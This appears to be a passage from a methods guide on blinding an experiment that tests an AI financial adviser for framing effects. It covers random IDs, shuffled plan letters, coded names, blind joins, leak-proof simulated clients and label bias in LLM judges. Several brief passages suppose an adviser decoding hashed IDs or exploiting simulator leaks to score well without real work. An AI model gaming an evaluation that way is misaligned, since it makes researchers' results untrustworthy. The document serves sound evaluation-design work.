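Two random IDs can coincide, but this is very unlikely with 64 bits. Among n IDs of k bits there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^k, so the probability of any match is about n²/2^(k+1). For 2,400 IDs of 64 bits, that is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹³. With 32 bits it would be about 1 in 1,500. With 16 bits (four characters in the hexadecimal notation that `token_hex` uses), the researchers should expect about 44 matching pairs. The program checks for duplicates anyway, because the check takes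 almost no time.

The "x" at the front of each ID guards against a more likely accident, in which a spreadsheet program treats an ID as a number. A 64-bit ID has 16 hexadecimal characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. Among 2,400 such IDs, one or two on average will consist entirely of digits. Excel keeps only 15 significant digits of a number, so it may change the last digit of these IDs, and the records would then no longer match the key table. The "x" makes the spreadsheet treat the ID as text.

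### Ordering the runs

Shuffling the rows before the first conversation keeps the creation times from revealing the frame, because a late conversation is as likely to have one frame as the other. With 600 rows, a plain shuffle is enough, since it will usually put between 144 and 156 of the 300 gain conversations in the first half.

Even perfectly opaque IDs can't remove differences caused by the order in which the researchers run the conversations. After the KDD Cup, Perlich and colleagues tested whether the images would still have revealed a patient's group if the organisers had removed the patient numbers. Using only harmless spots in the images, a simple model identified patients from the lowest range of numbers with an AUC of 0.87 and those from the highest with 0.75. The images still contained traces of how or when the organisers had collected them. Similarly, if the researchers ran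 all the gain conversations on Monday, the company behind the adviser updated the model on Wednesday, and the researchers ran the loss conversations on Thursday, the transcripts would differ for a reason unrelated to framing.

*Methods for a blind analysis of isobar data* (Adam, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2019) describes how physicists in the STAR collaboration dealt with this problem on a much larger scale. They compared collisions of ruthenium nuclei with collisions of zirconium nuclei, looking for a difference of about 3%. The accelerator switched frequently between the two kinds of nuclei, so that slow changes in the detector affected both alike. The collaboration then hid the time stamps, event numbers and real run numbers from the analysts. It also discarded about 10% of the events at random, because an analyst could otherwise have identified the nuclei by counting events.

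### Why a hash is not enough

Some programs compute an ID from the record instead of drawing it at random, usually with a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking string of fixed length. If there are few possible inputs, someone can work out which one produced an ID by hashing them all, even though nobody knows how to run a good hash function backwards. The savings experiment has two frames and 60 clients, so someone who suspects that the IDs are hashes of texts like `loss|client_017` can hash all 120 combinations in well under a second and look up every ID in the resulting list.

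The five conversations that a client has in one frame would also share an ID. Adding the repetition number fixes this, but there are still only 600 combinations to try. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret that only the orchestrator has, resists the attack as long as the secret is safe. Random IDs avoid both problems and need no key.

An adviser that can only talk is very unlikely to compute a hash unaided. The threat becomes realistic if it can run code and has seen the format, perhaps because it can open the orchestrator's program. An impatient analyst could do the same. In *Blinding for precision scattering experiments*, which describes the Muon Scattering Experiment, Bernauer, Cline and colleagues (2023) recommend deciding in advance which threats to guard against. They wanted to prevent bias, accidental release of results, and anyone undoing the blinding by deleting a line of code.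 They did not try to stop a malicious colleague with a lot of computing power, and they acknowledge that part of their encryption is weak for that reason.

It is often best to leave the ID out of the prompt. In the earlier pseudocode, the adviser's prompt contains only the plan sheet, and the ID appears only in the name of the saved file. The judge doesn't need an ID either, since the orchestrator keeps track of which transcript it sent and stores the score in the right place. Visible IDs are useful mainly when people score transcripts by hand.

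### Letters for the options

The adviser has to name the plan it recommends, so each plan needs an ID that the adviser can see. "Plan A", "Plan B" and "Plan C" are neutral enough, but language models favour some letters and positions over others. *SCOPE* (2025) found that the ChatGPT and LLaMA models it tested chose the first of four options most often, whereas Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the last most often. A correction that works for one model can therefore make the bias worse in another.

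Newer models are usually less biased by answer position. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models over 14,000 multiple-choice questions four times, putting the right answer at A, B, C and D in turn. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst positions, for models without extended reasoning. The Chinese results come from a smaller set of translated questions.

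| Model | Direct answer | "Let's think step by step" | Step by step, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Li and colleagues report that the position of the options has almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering. But their questions have right answers, and a strong model knows most of them. An adviser model choosing between three reasonable savings plans may be less certain, so position could matter more.

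The letters always ran from A to D down the page, so these results can't show whether a model prefers the letter A or the first position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoid option D, which leaves the same ambiguity between letter and position. The savings experiment doesn't need to separate the two, because shuffling the plans under fixed letters balances both.

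Three plans can be listed in six orders. With 300 conversations per frame, the orchestrator can use each order 50 times, so that each plan appears under each letter 100 times. Each client has only five conversations per frame, so it misses one order. If ten clients miss each order, every order is still used 50 times. Each client should also get the same five orders in both frames, so that the frames differ only in wording.

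Shuffling ensures that the three plans benefit equally from the adviser's preference for the label "Plan A". The preference still adds noise and lowers the share of correct recommendations a little.

The shuffle should come last, after the plan sheet is finished. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) tested models that write multiple-choice questions and found that most tended to put the right answer at A in mathematics. The bias was stronger in some larger models than in smaller ones. If a model helps to write the plans, it may well put the best plan in the position it uses most often.

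### Replacing real names with codes

The plans in the savings experiment are invented. If they were real funds, the adviser might recommend one because of information about it in its training data. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) proposes replacing real names with codes and measuring how much the answers change.

The researcher first replaces each name with a random code, such as `Gene_088`. The code stays the same in every table, because the model has to combine information about one gene from several sources. Judges' copies follow the opposite rule, because a link between their records would do harm. The researcher then checks for other details that could reveal a name, and shuffles the rows. One fresh session of the model receives the coded version and another receives the version with names. After comparing the two answers, the researcher translates the codes back into names.

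Cuccarese gave Claude data on 100 genes for each of four cancers and asked it to rank the 20 best drug targets from the data alone. On average, 16% of the top 20 changed when codes replaced the gene names. The gene KRAS came first in colorectal cancer under its name and fifth under its code. The model justified the first place by mentioning existing drugs against KRAS, which were not in the data. DPP8, a less famous gene with the strongest signal of its kind in the brain-cancer data, came third under its code and ninth under its name.

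The model might give a different list if it received the same prompt twice, and Cuccarese ran each cancer comparison only once, so some of the 16% may be ordinary variation. In a second test, the model chose the 20 best-value shares among about 500 large American companies, in five runs with different random seeds. On average, about seven of the 20 changed. Two companies rose in four of the five runs when the model saw their ticker symbols, which is harder to explain by chance.

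Comparing the named and coded answers gives an estimate of how much the answer depends on the name, but neither test shows that the coded answers are better. Both versions of the cancer lists contained the same number of genes that approved drugs already target, and if a model has learned that KRAS is treatable, that is a good reason to rank it highly.

Codes can't hide an identity that shows in the data. A smartphone company worth three trillion dollars is recognisable as Apple under any code, and a gene mutated in 42% of colorectal cancers is recognisable as KRAS. Researchers can blur or omit such figures, but they may need them for the experiment. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) describes a thorough procedure for texts about companies. The procedure masks names, places, products, dates and all numbers, then tests whether the company is still identifiable. If it is, a model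 paraphrases the text, and further rounds use more aggressive instructions. Applied to the savings plans, this would remove the interest rates and risk figures that the adviser needs to make a recommendation.

Some names also contain information necessary for the task. The ending "-mab" identifies a drug as a monoclonal antibody, and a chemical name can describe a molecule's structure. Replacing such names with codes would change the problem the model has to solve.

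### Finishing the analysis before opening the key

*Post-hoc joining* means merging the key table with the outputs and scores only after the scores are final. As few decisions as possible should remain by then, because anyone who knows which frame is which can favour the hypothesis without noticing.

Extracting the recommendation from each transcript is one such decision. If the adviser says "Plan A would suit you, though C is safer", someone has to decide whether to record a letter or mark the case as unclear. A program or a fresh model session can do this for all 600 transcripts before anyone opens the key, because the task doesn't require knowing which plan each letter stands for.

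Exclusions are harder to keep blind, because somebody who reads a transcript to decide whether it is usable will see the frame in the wording. Rules that a program can apply are better, such as "exclude the conversation if the adviser recommends no plan" or "repeat a judge's score once if the reply contains no number". The researchers should still compare the number of exclusions between conditions after opening the key. If the adviser fails to recommend a plan in 30 loss conversations and 5 gain conversations, the difference is itself a result, and dropping those conversations could distort the other results.

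Hiding only the scores from the person who makes these decisions is not enough to prevent bias. *Treatment Effect Bias from Sample Snooping* (2020) showed this for the common practice of letting analysts see everything except the outcomes while they design a study. In the savings experiment, an analyst who knew the frames could raise the average pressure in the loss frame without seeing any scores, by dropping loss conversations with unusually relaxed clients.

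The analyst can write and test the whole analysis on scrambled labels. A colleague who holds the key shuffles the frame codes among each client's ten conversations, so every client still has five of each. The analyst can then see every score and fix bugs, and any difference between the groups is due to chance. According to PsyPost's *Blind analysis could reduce bias in social science biology research*, scrambling the labels can be as simple as asking a colleague down the hall to do it.

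A variant includes the real labels among the false ones. In *Brain and psychological determinants of placebo pill response in chronic pain patients*, the analysts ran every analysis with three codings of the groups, without knowing which one was real. This lets analysts decide how to interpret each result before anyone knows which coding is real. If the effect is large, though, the real coding will stand out, so plain scrambling is safer while the analysis is still changing.

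Adam and colleagues describe a stricter version in three steps. The analysts first wrote their programs using files that mixed both kinds of collision. They then received unlabelled files that each contained only one kind, but were too small for the analysts to tell which, and could make only the corrections that varied from run to run. Finally, they ran the frozen programs on the fully labelled data. Afterwards they could correct only arithmetic errors and unintended departures from the documented procedure, and they had to publish the uncorrected result as well. Specialists who needed the real labels to calibrate the detector took no part in the blind analyses.

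*Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) says that an analysis is fully blind only if the researchers accept its result without changing any step. It also says that the final result must exclude any early data used to design the analysis. So if the researchers analysed a savings pilot with the real labels, they can't count its conversations towards the 600.

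Under such a strict rule, blinding can hide a real fault until the researchers can no longer fix it while still blind. Bernauer and colleagues reduce this risk by opening their data in stages, starting with the measurements that nobody disputes. The researchers in the savings experiment could similarly open the key for ten clients first, provided they decide beforehand what they will do if something is wrong.

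### Who keeps the key

A key table in the same folder as the scores is tempting to open, even with a warning in its name. *When randomisation goes horribly wrong* (Yelland, Lange and colleagues, 2025) mentions a trial of antibiotics in ambulances in which some staff kept opening sealed envelopes until they found one with an instruction to give the drug, so 57% of patients ended up in the antibiotic group instead of half. *Fostering professional vision in clinical ward rounds through digital simulation-based learning*, a protocol for four studies of medical training, puts the group labels in a separate file that the eye-tracking analyst can't open until the main measurements are complete.

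Losing the key would be worse than leaking it, because without it nobody could tell which conversations belonged to which frame. Yelland and colleagues advise giving several people outside the trial access to it. Bernauer and colleagues guard against both loss and leaks by encrypting the key for three people, any two of whom can open it together. For a small experiment, giving the key to a colleague who doesn't work on the analysis and keeping a backup in a second place is probably enough.

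Clinical trials also have a code-break procedure, which sets out when a doctor may learn what one patient received, normally only in an emergency. Here, the equivalent of an emergency is a fault that somebody can't diagnose without knowing the frame. The colleague with the key can then look up the row for that conversation and note who asked, when and why. If the IDs are random, this reveals the frame of that conversation only.

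### Joining the tables

The three conversations below show how the join works, with IDs shortened to four characters. The key table contains the following rows.

| Conversation | Judges' copies | Client | Frame | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9f2c | e5d3, 0a91, 77f8 | 017 | loss | growth | locked | steady |
| 41be | b26a, 5c0e, d914 | 017 | gain | steady | growth | locked |
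| c07a | 38f1, a4b7, 6e2d | 042 | loss | growth | steady | locked |

The researchers finalized the results before opening the key. The results contain no frames or plan names, and the pressure scores run from 1 to 7.

| Conversation | Recommended |
|---|---|
| 9f2c | Plan C |
| 41be | Plan A |
| c07a | Plan B |

| Judge's copy | Pressure |
|---|---|
| e5d3 | 6 |
| 0a91 | 5 |
| 77f8 | 5 |
| b26a | 3 |
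| 5c0e | 2 |
| d914 | 4 |
| 38f1 | 7 |
| a4b7 | 5 |
| 6e2d | 6 |

A third file lists the best-suited plan for each client, which is steady for client 017 and growth for client 042. The program uses the key to match each letter to its plan and each judge's copy to its conversation, then averages the three scores.

| Conversation | Frame | Chosen plan | Best plan | Fit | Mean pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
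| 9f2c | loss | steady | steady | 1 | 5.3 |
| 41be | gain | steady | steady | 1 | 3.0 |
| c07a | loss | steady | growth | 0 | 6.0 |

The program sets the fit to 1 if the chosen plan matches the best plan and to 0 otherwise, so no judge needs the client's profile.

Joins can go wrong without producing an error message. Many programs drop rows that have no match, so three damaged IDs would turn 600 conversations into 597. A duplicate ID in the key table creates extra rows. If somebody pastes two tables side by side instead of matching the IDs, sorting one of them puts almost every label on the wrong row. The program should therefore stop unless it finds 600 conversations, 300 per frame, with three scores for each conversation. Excluded conversations should stay in the table, marked as excluded, so that these totals don't change.

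Correct totals don't prove that the labels are the right way round, since swapping all of them still leaves 300 in each frame. Labels were swapped like this in a trial of a programme to help people with chronic lung disease manage their condition. According to the retraction notice quoted in FlowingData's *Study retracted after finding a mistaken recoding of the data* (2019), somebody reversed the groups while changing their codes from 1 and 2 to 0 and 1. The original article reported fewer hospital admissions and emergency visits among patients in the programme. NEJM Journal Watch gives the corrected figures as 1.4 in the programme group and 0.7 in the usual-care group over six months, so the programme seemed to do harm.

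The analyst in that trial had run tests, but the output didn't show the names of the groups. A blind analysis has the same weakness, because the results look equally plausible whichever group is which until somebody attaches the names. Yelland and colleagues recommend checking a measurement that must differ between the groups, such as blood levels of ferritin, a protein that stores iron, in a trial of iron supplements. The savings experiment allows an even better check because the orchestrator has saved every prompt. The program can confirm that all 300 conversations labelled "loss" have the words "lost part of their deposit" in the adviser's prompt and that none of the others do.

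If a check fails in the savings experiment, the researchers can leave the original files untouched, correct the program and run the whole join again. Correcting a single row by hand can add a second error. *Applying the intention-to-treat principle in practice* describes a trial in which participant 3113 received the bottle labelled 3133. When participant 3133 arrived and that bottle was missing, a staff member handed over bottle 3113 to compensate. The two numbers belonged to different treatments, so both people were now taking the wrong capsules.

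## Stopping the simulated target from giving the answer away

A random ID can hide a frame or a plan because nobody in the conversation needs to know what it stands for. The client's profile is harder to protect because the simulator needs it to play the client, and the orchestrator passes everything the client says to the adviser. Separate sessions stop the adviser from reading the profile directly, but the client can still recite it.

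The simulated client should answer from its profile when the adviser asks a relevant question, such as when the client will need the money. The simulator leaks if it reveals something a real client wouldn't know, such as which plan suits them best, or if it volunteers facts that the adviser should have to ask for. Either way, the adviser scores well without doing the work that the experiment measures.

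### Three ways to reveal a plan

Suppose the researchers had ignored their access table and told the simulator which plan suits client 017, so that it would know when to accept. This is the steady plan, which returns 3% a year and allows withdrawals at any time. The adviser sees it as Plan C. The client could then give it away in three ways:

- A verbatim leak repeats the researchers' text: "I'd like an average return of 3% a year, and I want to withdraw at any time."
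- A paraphrased leak uses other words: "I'd take the lowest return on your list if I could get at my money whenever I liked." The client hasn't seen the list, so it shouldn't know how the plans compare.
- A leak through eagerness to agree needs no description at all. The client hesitates over Plan A, hesitates over Plan B and calls Plan C perfect.

Searching the transcripts for "3%" would catch only the verbatim leak. The simulated target's eagerness is the hardest leak to spot, because each reply looks natural by itself. An adviser that understands nothing about savings could still find the best plan within three attempts by following that eagerness, much as the horse Clever Hans kept tapping until the questioner's head moved.

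A client that agrees to everything doesn't reveal the best plan, but its acceptance can't be used to judge the quality of the advice. The adviser also meets no resistance, so the pressure scores may be low in both frames. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Nair, Wu and Wang, 2026) reports that simulated users tend to accept most film recommendations whatever their stated preferences, while real users reject nearly half.

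Simulators can do better than this. *Concept* (2024) instructed a simulated user to keep asking whether a film matched its preferences. Two people who checked it found that it accepted a clearly unsuitable recommendation in only 7.44% of cases. That figure seems to be a percentage of all the cases checked, so the simulated user could have accepted a higher percentage of the unsuitable recommendations.

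*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues) collected conversations between real people and both good and bad recommenders, which lets researchers check whether a simulated user gets as dissatisfied as a person would. The savings experiment could include a similar check, in which a deliberately bad adviser recommends the five-year plan to simulated clients who need their money in two years. If most of these clients accept, the simulator needs to be improved.

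### Simulated users who knew the film

Some of the best evidence on leaks comes from conversational recommender systems, programs that suggest films or products in a chat. Testing them on people is slow and expensive, so a 2023 method called iEvaLM used a language model as the user. Each test started from a conversation between people about films, and the system had to find a target film. The simulated user was given the target's title and talked to the system for up to five turns.

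Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024), in *How Reliable is Your Simulator?*, found that the target item's title often reached the system, either because the earlier human conversation contained it or because the simulated user said it. They recalculated the scores without the successful conversations that contained either leak. The table shows how often the target was among a system's top ten suggestions on ReDial, a collection of film conversations.

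| System | All conversations | Without leaked successes |
|---|---|---|
| KBRD | 22.9% | 14.3% |
| BARCOR | 19.0% | 18.7% |
| UniCRS | 45.4% | 24.5% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 53.9% | 27.1% |

The leaks changed the ranking as well as the scores. KBRD beat BARCOR when leaked successes were counted but lost when they were excluded, so a researcher who counted them would have picked the wrong model. Leaks don't cancel out in a comparison because models that are better at exploiting them gain more.

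However, the recalculated scores are probably too low. ChatGPT might have found some of the films without the leak, and the recalculation removes those successes along with the undeserved ones. The only way to find out how many is to run the conversations again with a simulator that can't leak.

Many of the successes also came in the first turn, before the system had used anything the simulated user said. In a second collection, OpenDialKG, most of the inflation came from the earlier human conversations, which no change to the simulator could have fixed. Researchers therefore need to check everything the tested model receives before the first question, as well as the simulator's replies.

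Zhu and colleagues then gave a new simulator only the target film's attributes, and revealed the title after the system had found the film. On ReDial, this nearly eliminated the simulator's leaks. Excluding leaked successes lowered the share of targets in the top 50 by 7% to 18% with the old simulator, but by at most 0.3% with the new one. Some leaks remained because of the model's knowledge of films. Its list of a favourite director's best work, for instance, could include the target. On OpenDialKG, excluding the new simulator's leaked successes still lowered the share of targets that ChatGPT ranked first from 42.9% to 39.1%.

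Later simulators use different methods to reveal less about the target. *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via Large Language Models* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) modified the 2023 simulator so that it made vague requests. *Snippet-based Conversational Recommender System* (Sun, Otani and colleagues, 2024) gave its simulator a favourable review of the target, a summary of other reviews and a list of attributes, with all proper nouns masked. The study also kept the simulated user's review out of the recommender's data so that the recommender could not find the target by matching phrases.

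Nair and colleagues went further and did not give the simulated user a target film. Instead, a model read up to five titles from a real person's viewing history and described that person's taste without naming any of them. For example, *The Godfather*, *Goodfellas* and *Casino* become a preference for character-driven crime dramas with moral ambiguity. This prevents the simulator from repeating the titles, but the summary loses detail, so two people with quite different histories could get the same one.

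### One writer or two

Having one model write the whole conversation, both adviser and client, takes less compute than running two sessions, but it removes the information barrier. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this in *Is this the real life?*. In their scenarios, two characters with private goals meet, such as a seller asking $100 for an antique chair and a buyer who wants to pay $80. In one version, a single model was given both goals and wrote all the dialogue. In another, each character had its own model, which was given only that character's goal.

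When the characters bargained, they reached a deal in 94% of the single writer's conversations and 30% of the separate models' conversations. In another task, two strangers at a party each had a list of friends and had to find one they shared. On average, the shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the conversation with a single writer and 39% of the way through with separate models. In one of the single writer's conversations, a character makes small talk and then asks about the shared friend by name, "do you know Jacob?"

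In a third version, which helps explain the gap, each character again had its own model, but both models were given both characters' goals and secrets. In the search for a shared friend, these models achieved their goals about as well as the single writer, so the gap there came from the difference in information. In bargaining, they did significantly worse than the single writer despite having the same information. A single model writing both characters seems to favour stories that end in agreement. In the savings experiment, it could therefore make the adviser look better at finding out what the client needs and the client look easier to persuade.

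The models in these tests, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, are old, and newer ones may be better at writing a character who lacks information they have. Readers may not notice the problem, because human raters found conversations written by a single model more natural than those between separate models. Zhou and colleagues recommend that every study state which method it used, because they had to read the code of one well-known simulation to find out.

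### Why telling the simulator to keep a secret isn't enough

Sun and colleagues conclude that instructions such as "never reveal which plan suits you best" can't prevent cheating and that the answer must be entirely absent from the simulator's context. Such an instruction forbids stating the answer, but the answer can still influence everything else the client says. If the adviser asks what matters most to the client, a simulator that knows the answer is Plan C may well stress easy withdrawals and say little about returns. Christian and Mazor found the same weakness when they told models to ignore a person's race and gender.

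There is also evidence that a secret can affect text that has nothing to do with it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them not to reveal it. All eight refused when asked directly, but a separate model trained for the purpose could often work out the number from their replies to unrelated requests. For two of the eight, it recovered every two-digit secret in the test.

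More forceful instructions often made the leak worse. With a one-line request for privacy, the trained model got 5% of the digits right from Claude Opus 4.6's replies, where guessing would give 10%. With a long formal confidentiality policy, it got 64%. From Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies, it got between 66% and 71% whatever the wording. Fairoze and colleagues suggest that a model avoids the number it has to protect, which makes the number's absence noticeable. Similarly, a client with strict orders never to mention Plan C might discuss Plans A and B at length but avoid discussing C.

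This result is less worrying for the savings experiment than it sounds. The strongest leaks came from requests for lists of numbers. The main test detected no leak from open-ended and conversational requests, although a later test with requests from real users found some. More importantly, the result shows that the text contains the information, not that an ordinary reader would use it. The adviser sees one conversation, and nobody has trained it to look for such traces. The danger would be greater if the researchers trained an adviser on thousands of conversations with the same simulator and rewarded it for choosing the right plan.

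### Choosing what the client knows and says

The most effective remedy is to give the simulator the client's preferences but not the answer. The simulated client then judges each plan as a real client would, by whether it fits their needs. It sometimes turns down the best plan by mistake, but this is acceptable in the savings experiment because the orchestrator determines the fit separately, by checking the adviser's recommendation against the list of best-suited plans.

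It is also better to write the 60 client profiles before looking at the plans, and then apply a fixed rule to find the best plan for each. If the researchers start with the steady plan and invent a client who would want it, the profile will tend to echo the plan's description.

Working out the fit separately doesn't stop the adviser from trying one plan after another until the client sounds pleased. The simplest solution is to count only the first plan the adviser clearly recommends. The conversation can continue after that, since the judges need to see how the adviser treats a reluctant client.

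A client that knows only its own preferences may still recite all of them in its first message. The adviser then has nothing to find out, and good and bad questioners get the same score. Bernard and Balog (2025), in *UserSimCRS v2*, describe a toolkit with a simulator that avoids this by separating the choice of facts from the wording. One component identifies what the recommender asked, another picks the fact to disclose, and a language model turns that fact into a sentence. A version for the savings experiment could look like this:

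```
FACTS = {"age": "61", "risk": "dislikes risk",
         "timing": "needs the money in two years"}

def client_reply(history, question):
    topic = classify(question, ["age", "risk", "timing", "other"])
    fact = FACTS.get(topic)             # nothing if the topic is "other"
    return put_into_words(history, question, fact)
```

The model that writes the client's reply sees only the spoken conversation and at most one new fact, so it can't reveal the rest of the profile. The step most likely to fail is classifying the adviser's questions. "How would you feel if the plan lost money?" is a question about risk, but a program could easily file it under "other". The client would then seem evasive, and the adviser would lose marks for a good question. The reply model also needs an instruction to stay noncommittal when it has no new fact, or it may invent a mortgage or a sick relative. Such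 details can vary with the experimental condition, as Gui and Toubia found with invented past prices.

Scripted replies give the researchers the most control. They write an answer to each likely question in advance, and the program returns it word for word, so nothing unplanned can leak and every adviser meets the same client. But the conversation becomes stilted, which may make the adviser suspect a test, and a script has no answer to an unexpected question. Bernard and Balog added a language model to their simulator partly because replies from templates were too uniform. Scripts suit short conversations with predictable questions, but releasing facts on request is probably the better compromise for ten messages of financial advice.

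As a backstop, the orchestrator can filter the client's messages. It has every figure on the plan sheet, so it can hold back any message that uses a plan's letter or exact return before the adviser has mentioned it. Paraphrases are harder to catch. A second model could look for them, but it would need to be given the secret and would still miss a lot. Fairoze and colleagues tested similar detectors on emails written by a model that had personal facts about a user in its context. They scored each detector by its rate of correct detections minus its rate of false alarms, so zero is no better than guessing. A model that looked for explicit mentions of a fact scored 0.06, and a model trained for the task scored 0.32. The filter should still look for explicit mentions, because an adviser is far more likely to act on a stated fact than on a faint trace.

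When the filter stops a message, the researchers can ask the simulator for a new reply or drop the conversation, but dropping it could bias the results. Clients in the loss frame may ask more about the figures and so trigger the filter more often, and dropping their conversations would then remove the most anxious clients from that frame only. The orchestrator should save the stopped messages and count them by frame once the key is open.

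### Answers the adviser can guess

An adviser can also find the best plan when nothing has leaked. If the steady plan is best for 40 of the 60 clients, an adviser that always recommends it is right two-thirds of the time. The simplest protection is to choose the clients so that each of the three plans is best for 20 of them, which reduces that adviser's success rate to one third.

An unbalanced set of clients can also produce a false framing effect. Suppose the steady plan suits 40 clients and each of the other two plans suits 10. An adviser that ignores the client recommends the steady plan half the time in the gain frame and, because the losses look worse, 80% of the time in the loss frame. It divides its other recommendations equally between the other two plans. It will be right 42% of the time in the gain frame and 57% in the loss frame, so the loss wording will appear to make it more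 responsive to clients. With 20 clients per plan, it would be right a third of the time in both frames.

Some secrets can be guessed from a single fact that the simulated user is allowed to reveal. Bernard and Balog illustrate their format with a user who wants a pop song by Pharrell Williams, and the target is "Happy". A recommender that learns the artist hardly needs to ask anything else. In the savings experiment, an adviser that learns the client is 61 may assume that the client dislikes risk and will need the money soon. Good advisers draw such conclusions, but if every older client is cautious, the experiment can't distinguish an adviser that asks from one that relies on stereotypes. Including a few 61-year-olds who enjoy risk and a few cautious 25-year-olds would help.

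The adviser may also share the judgement of whoever wrote the answers. If the same model chose the best plan for each client and then plays the adviser, its recommendations can match the answers without being good advice. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this with search systems in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. They reordered the systems' results with the same automatic method that later scored them. Twelve systems then scored above 0.95 out of 1 on that method, but only 0.68 to 0.72 when people judged the results. In the savings experiment, a written rule or a human expert should therefore determine the best plan.

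Researchers can measure how well the adviser guesses by asking it for a recommendation before the client has said anything. If it is right 35% of the time without a client and 70% with one, the conversation doubles its success rate. If it is already right 60% of the time without a client, either the set of clients is unbalanced or something in the starting prompt gives the answer away. Repeating the test with only the client's first message shows how much the client reveals without being asked.

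### A client that knows the frame

Information can also leak from the experimenter's records to the simulated client. If the simulator is given "condition=LOSS" and plays a more nervous client, a check limited to the adviser, which is the model being tested, would miss the problem because the adviser's prompts would still look clean.

This leak is easy to rule out, because the simulator's starting prompt doesn't need to differ between frames. The orchestrator saved 600 of these prompts, which should be exactly 60 different texts, each appearing ten times. If the researchers find a label in the prompts after the experiment, they can estimate its effect by sending the same adviser messages to the simulator with and without the label and comparing the replies. They would still have to rerun the affected conversations.

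The client may still hear the wording of the frame when the adviser says that 4 of every 100 savers lost part of their deposit. This isn't a leak, since a real client would hear it too and might well become nervous. But the loss wording can then raise the pressure both by changing the adviser directly and by changing the client's replies, which the adviser responds to. Researchers who want only the direct effect can give the client the same scripted replies in both frames. They can also compare the adviser's opening messages, which it writes before the client has reacted.

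## Keeping the judges blind without making them useless

The judges read the finished conversations and rate how much pressure the adviser applied. They need enough information to recognise pressure, but nothing that tells them how much of it to expect. Five pieces of information can bias their scores:

- The frame label leads a judge to expect more pressure in conversations marked "loss".
- The name of the model that played the adviser brings in the judge's opinion of that model or its developer.
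- The hypothesis tells the judge which scores the researchers hope for.
- An expected score, such as the average from a pilot, pulls new scores towards it.
- Another judge's score probably does the same. It also makes agreement between the judges meaningless, because they no longer reach their scores independently.

### The same text under different labels

Researchers can measure the effect of a label by changing the label and leaving the text alone. Popov (2026) did this in *Same Text, Different Filename* with four texts written without help from a language model. Three judges (Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon) scored the quality of the writing from 0 to 10. Each text appeared under six file names, including `Document.md`, `Document_from_Sergey.md` and `Document_from_Claude.md`, and each judge scored every combination of text and file name 152 times.

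Naming a language model in the file name had small effects on average. Compared with a neutral name or the name Sergey, it lowered the marks GPT gave by 0.09 points and those Gemini gave by 0.20, and raised those Claude gave by 0.12. The effects on single texts were much larger. Changing the file name of a book extract moved Claude's average mark for it by up to 0.85 points, nearly half the gap between the texts Claude marked highest and lowest. When the file name credited Claude instead of a rival model, Claude's mark rose by 0.75 for an exam answer and fell by 0.56 for the book extract.

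A researcher therefore can't measure a label's effect once and subtract it from every score, so removing the label is easier than correcting for it. The effect also depends on how the judge receives the label. In a small test with one text, crediting the text to Claude raised the mark when the file name was in the prompt and lowered it when Claude opened an uploaded file.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested labels that name no model. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rated the sets from 1 to 7. The researchers paired one of a judge's own sets with another model's set that the judge had rated about equally without labels. They then presented each set once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

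The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points, and all ten judges gave higher scores under it. Whether the judge had really chosen the set made no significant difference. Six judges both raised the scores of sets labelled as their own and lowered the scores of the others. A second test used full research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. In this test, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale but lowered the score for feasibility.

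An orchestrator could give a judge this kind of label by accident. If it sends the transcript as chat history, with the adviser's messages where the judge's own earlier replies would go, the judge may treat them as its own. This is a guess, because Chae and colleagues tested only explicit labels. Pasting the whole transcript into the prompt as one block of text avoids the risk.

Labels for human sources can also affect a model's ratings. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on controversial topics. Each statement appeared without a source and under nine attributions, including a person from France, China or the United States. According to Popov, they found a bias against sources labelled as Chinese.

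### Judges that favour related models

Judges may also favour a model when no label names it. This is difficult to measure, because a judge that gives its own family high scores may come from a family that writes well. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations using four families of openly available models. For each of 194 prompts, one judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families, in both orders. No judge scored answers it had written, so the study measured a preference for related models.

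The table shows each family's share of the available support, where a win counts as one and a tie as a half.

| Family | Support for it from its own judge | Support for it from the other judges | Its own judge's support for other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 48.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 46.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 48.6% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 50.1% |

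Awuni and colleagues measured each judge's bias by comparing its support for its own family's answers with other judges' support for the same answers. The Qwen and Yi judges were equally biased, each giving its own family 7.6 points more than the other judges did. The advantage ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and it remained when the researchers took human opinions of the answers into account. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families is misleading, because it makes the Qwen judge look very biased, with a gap of 16 points, and the Yi judge fair, when the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly.

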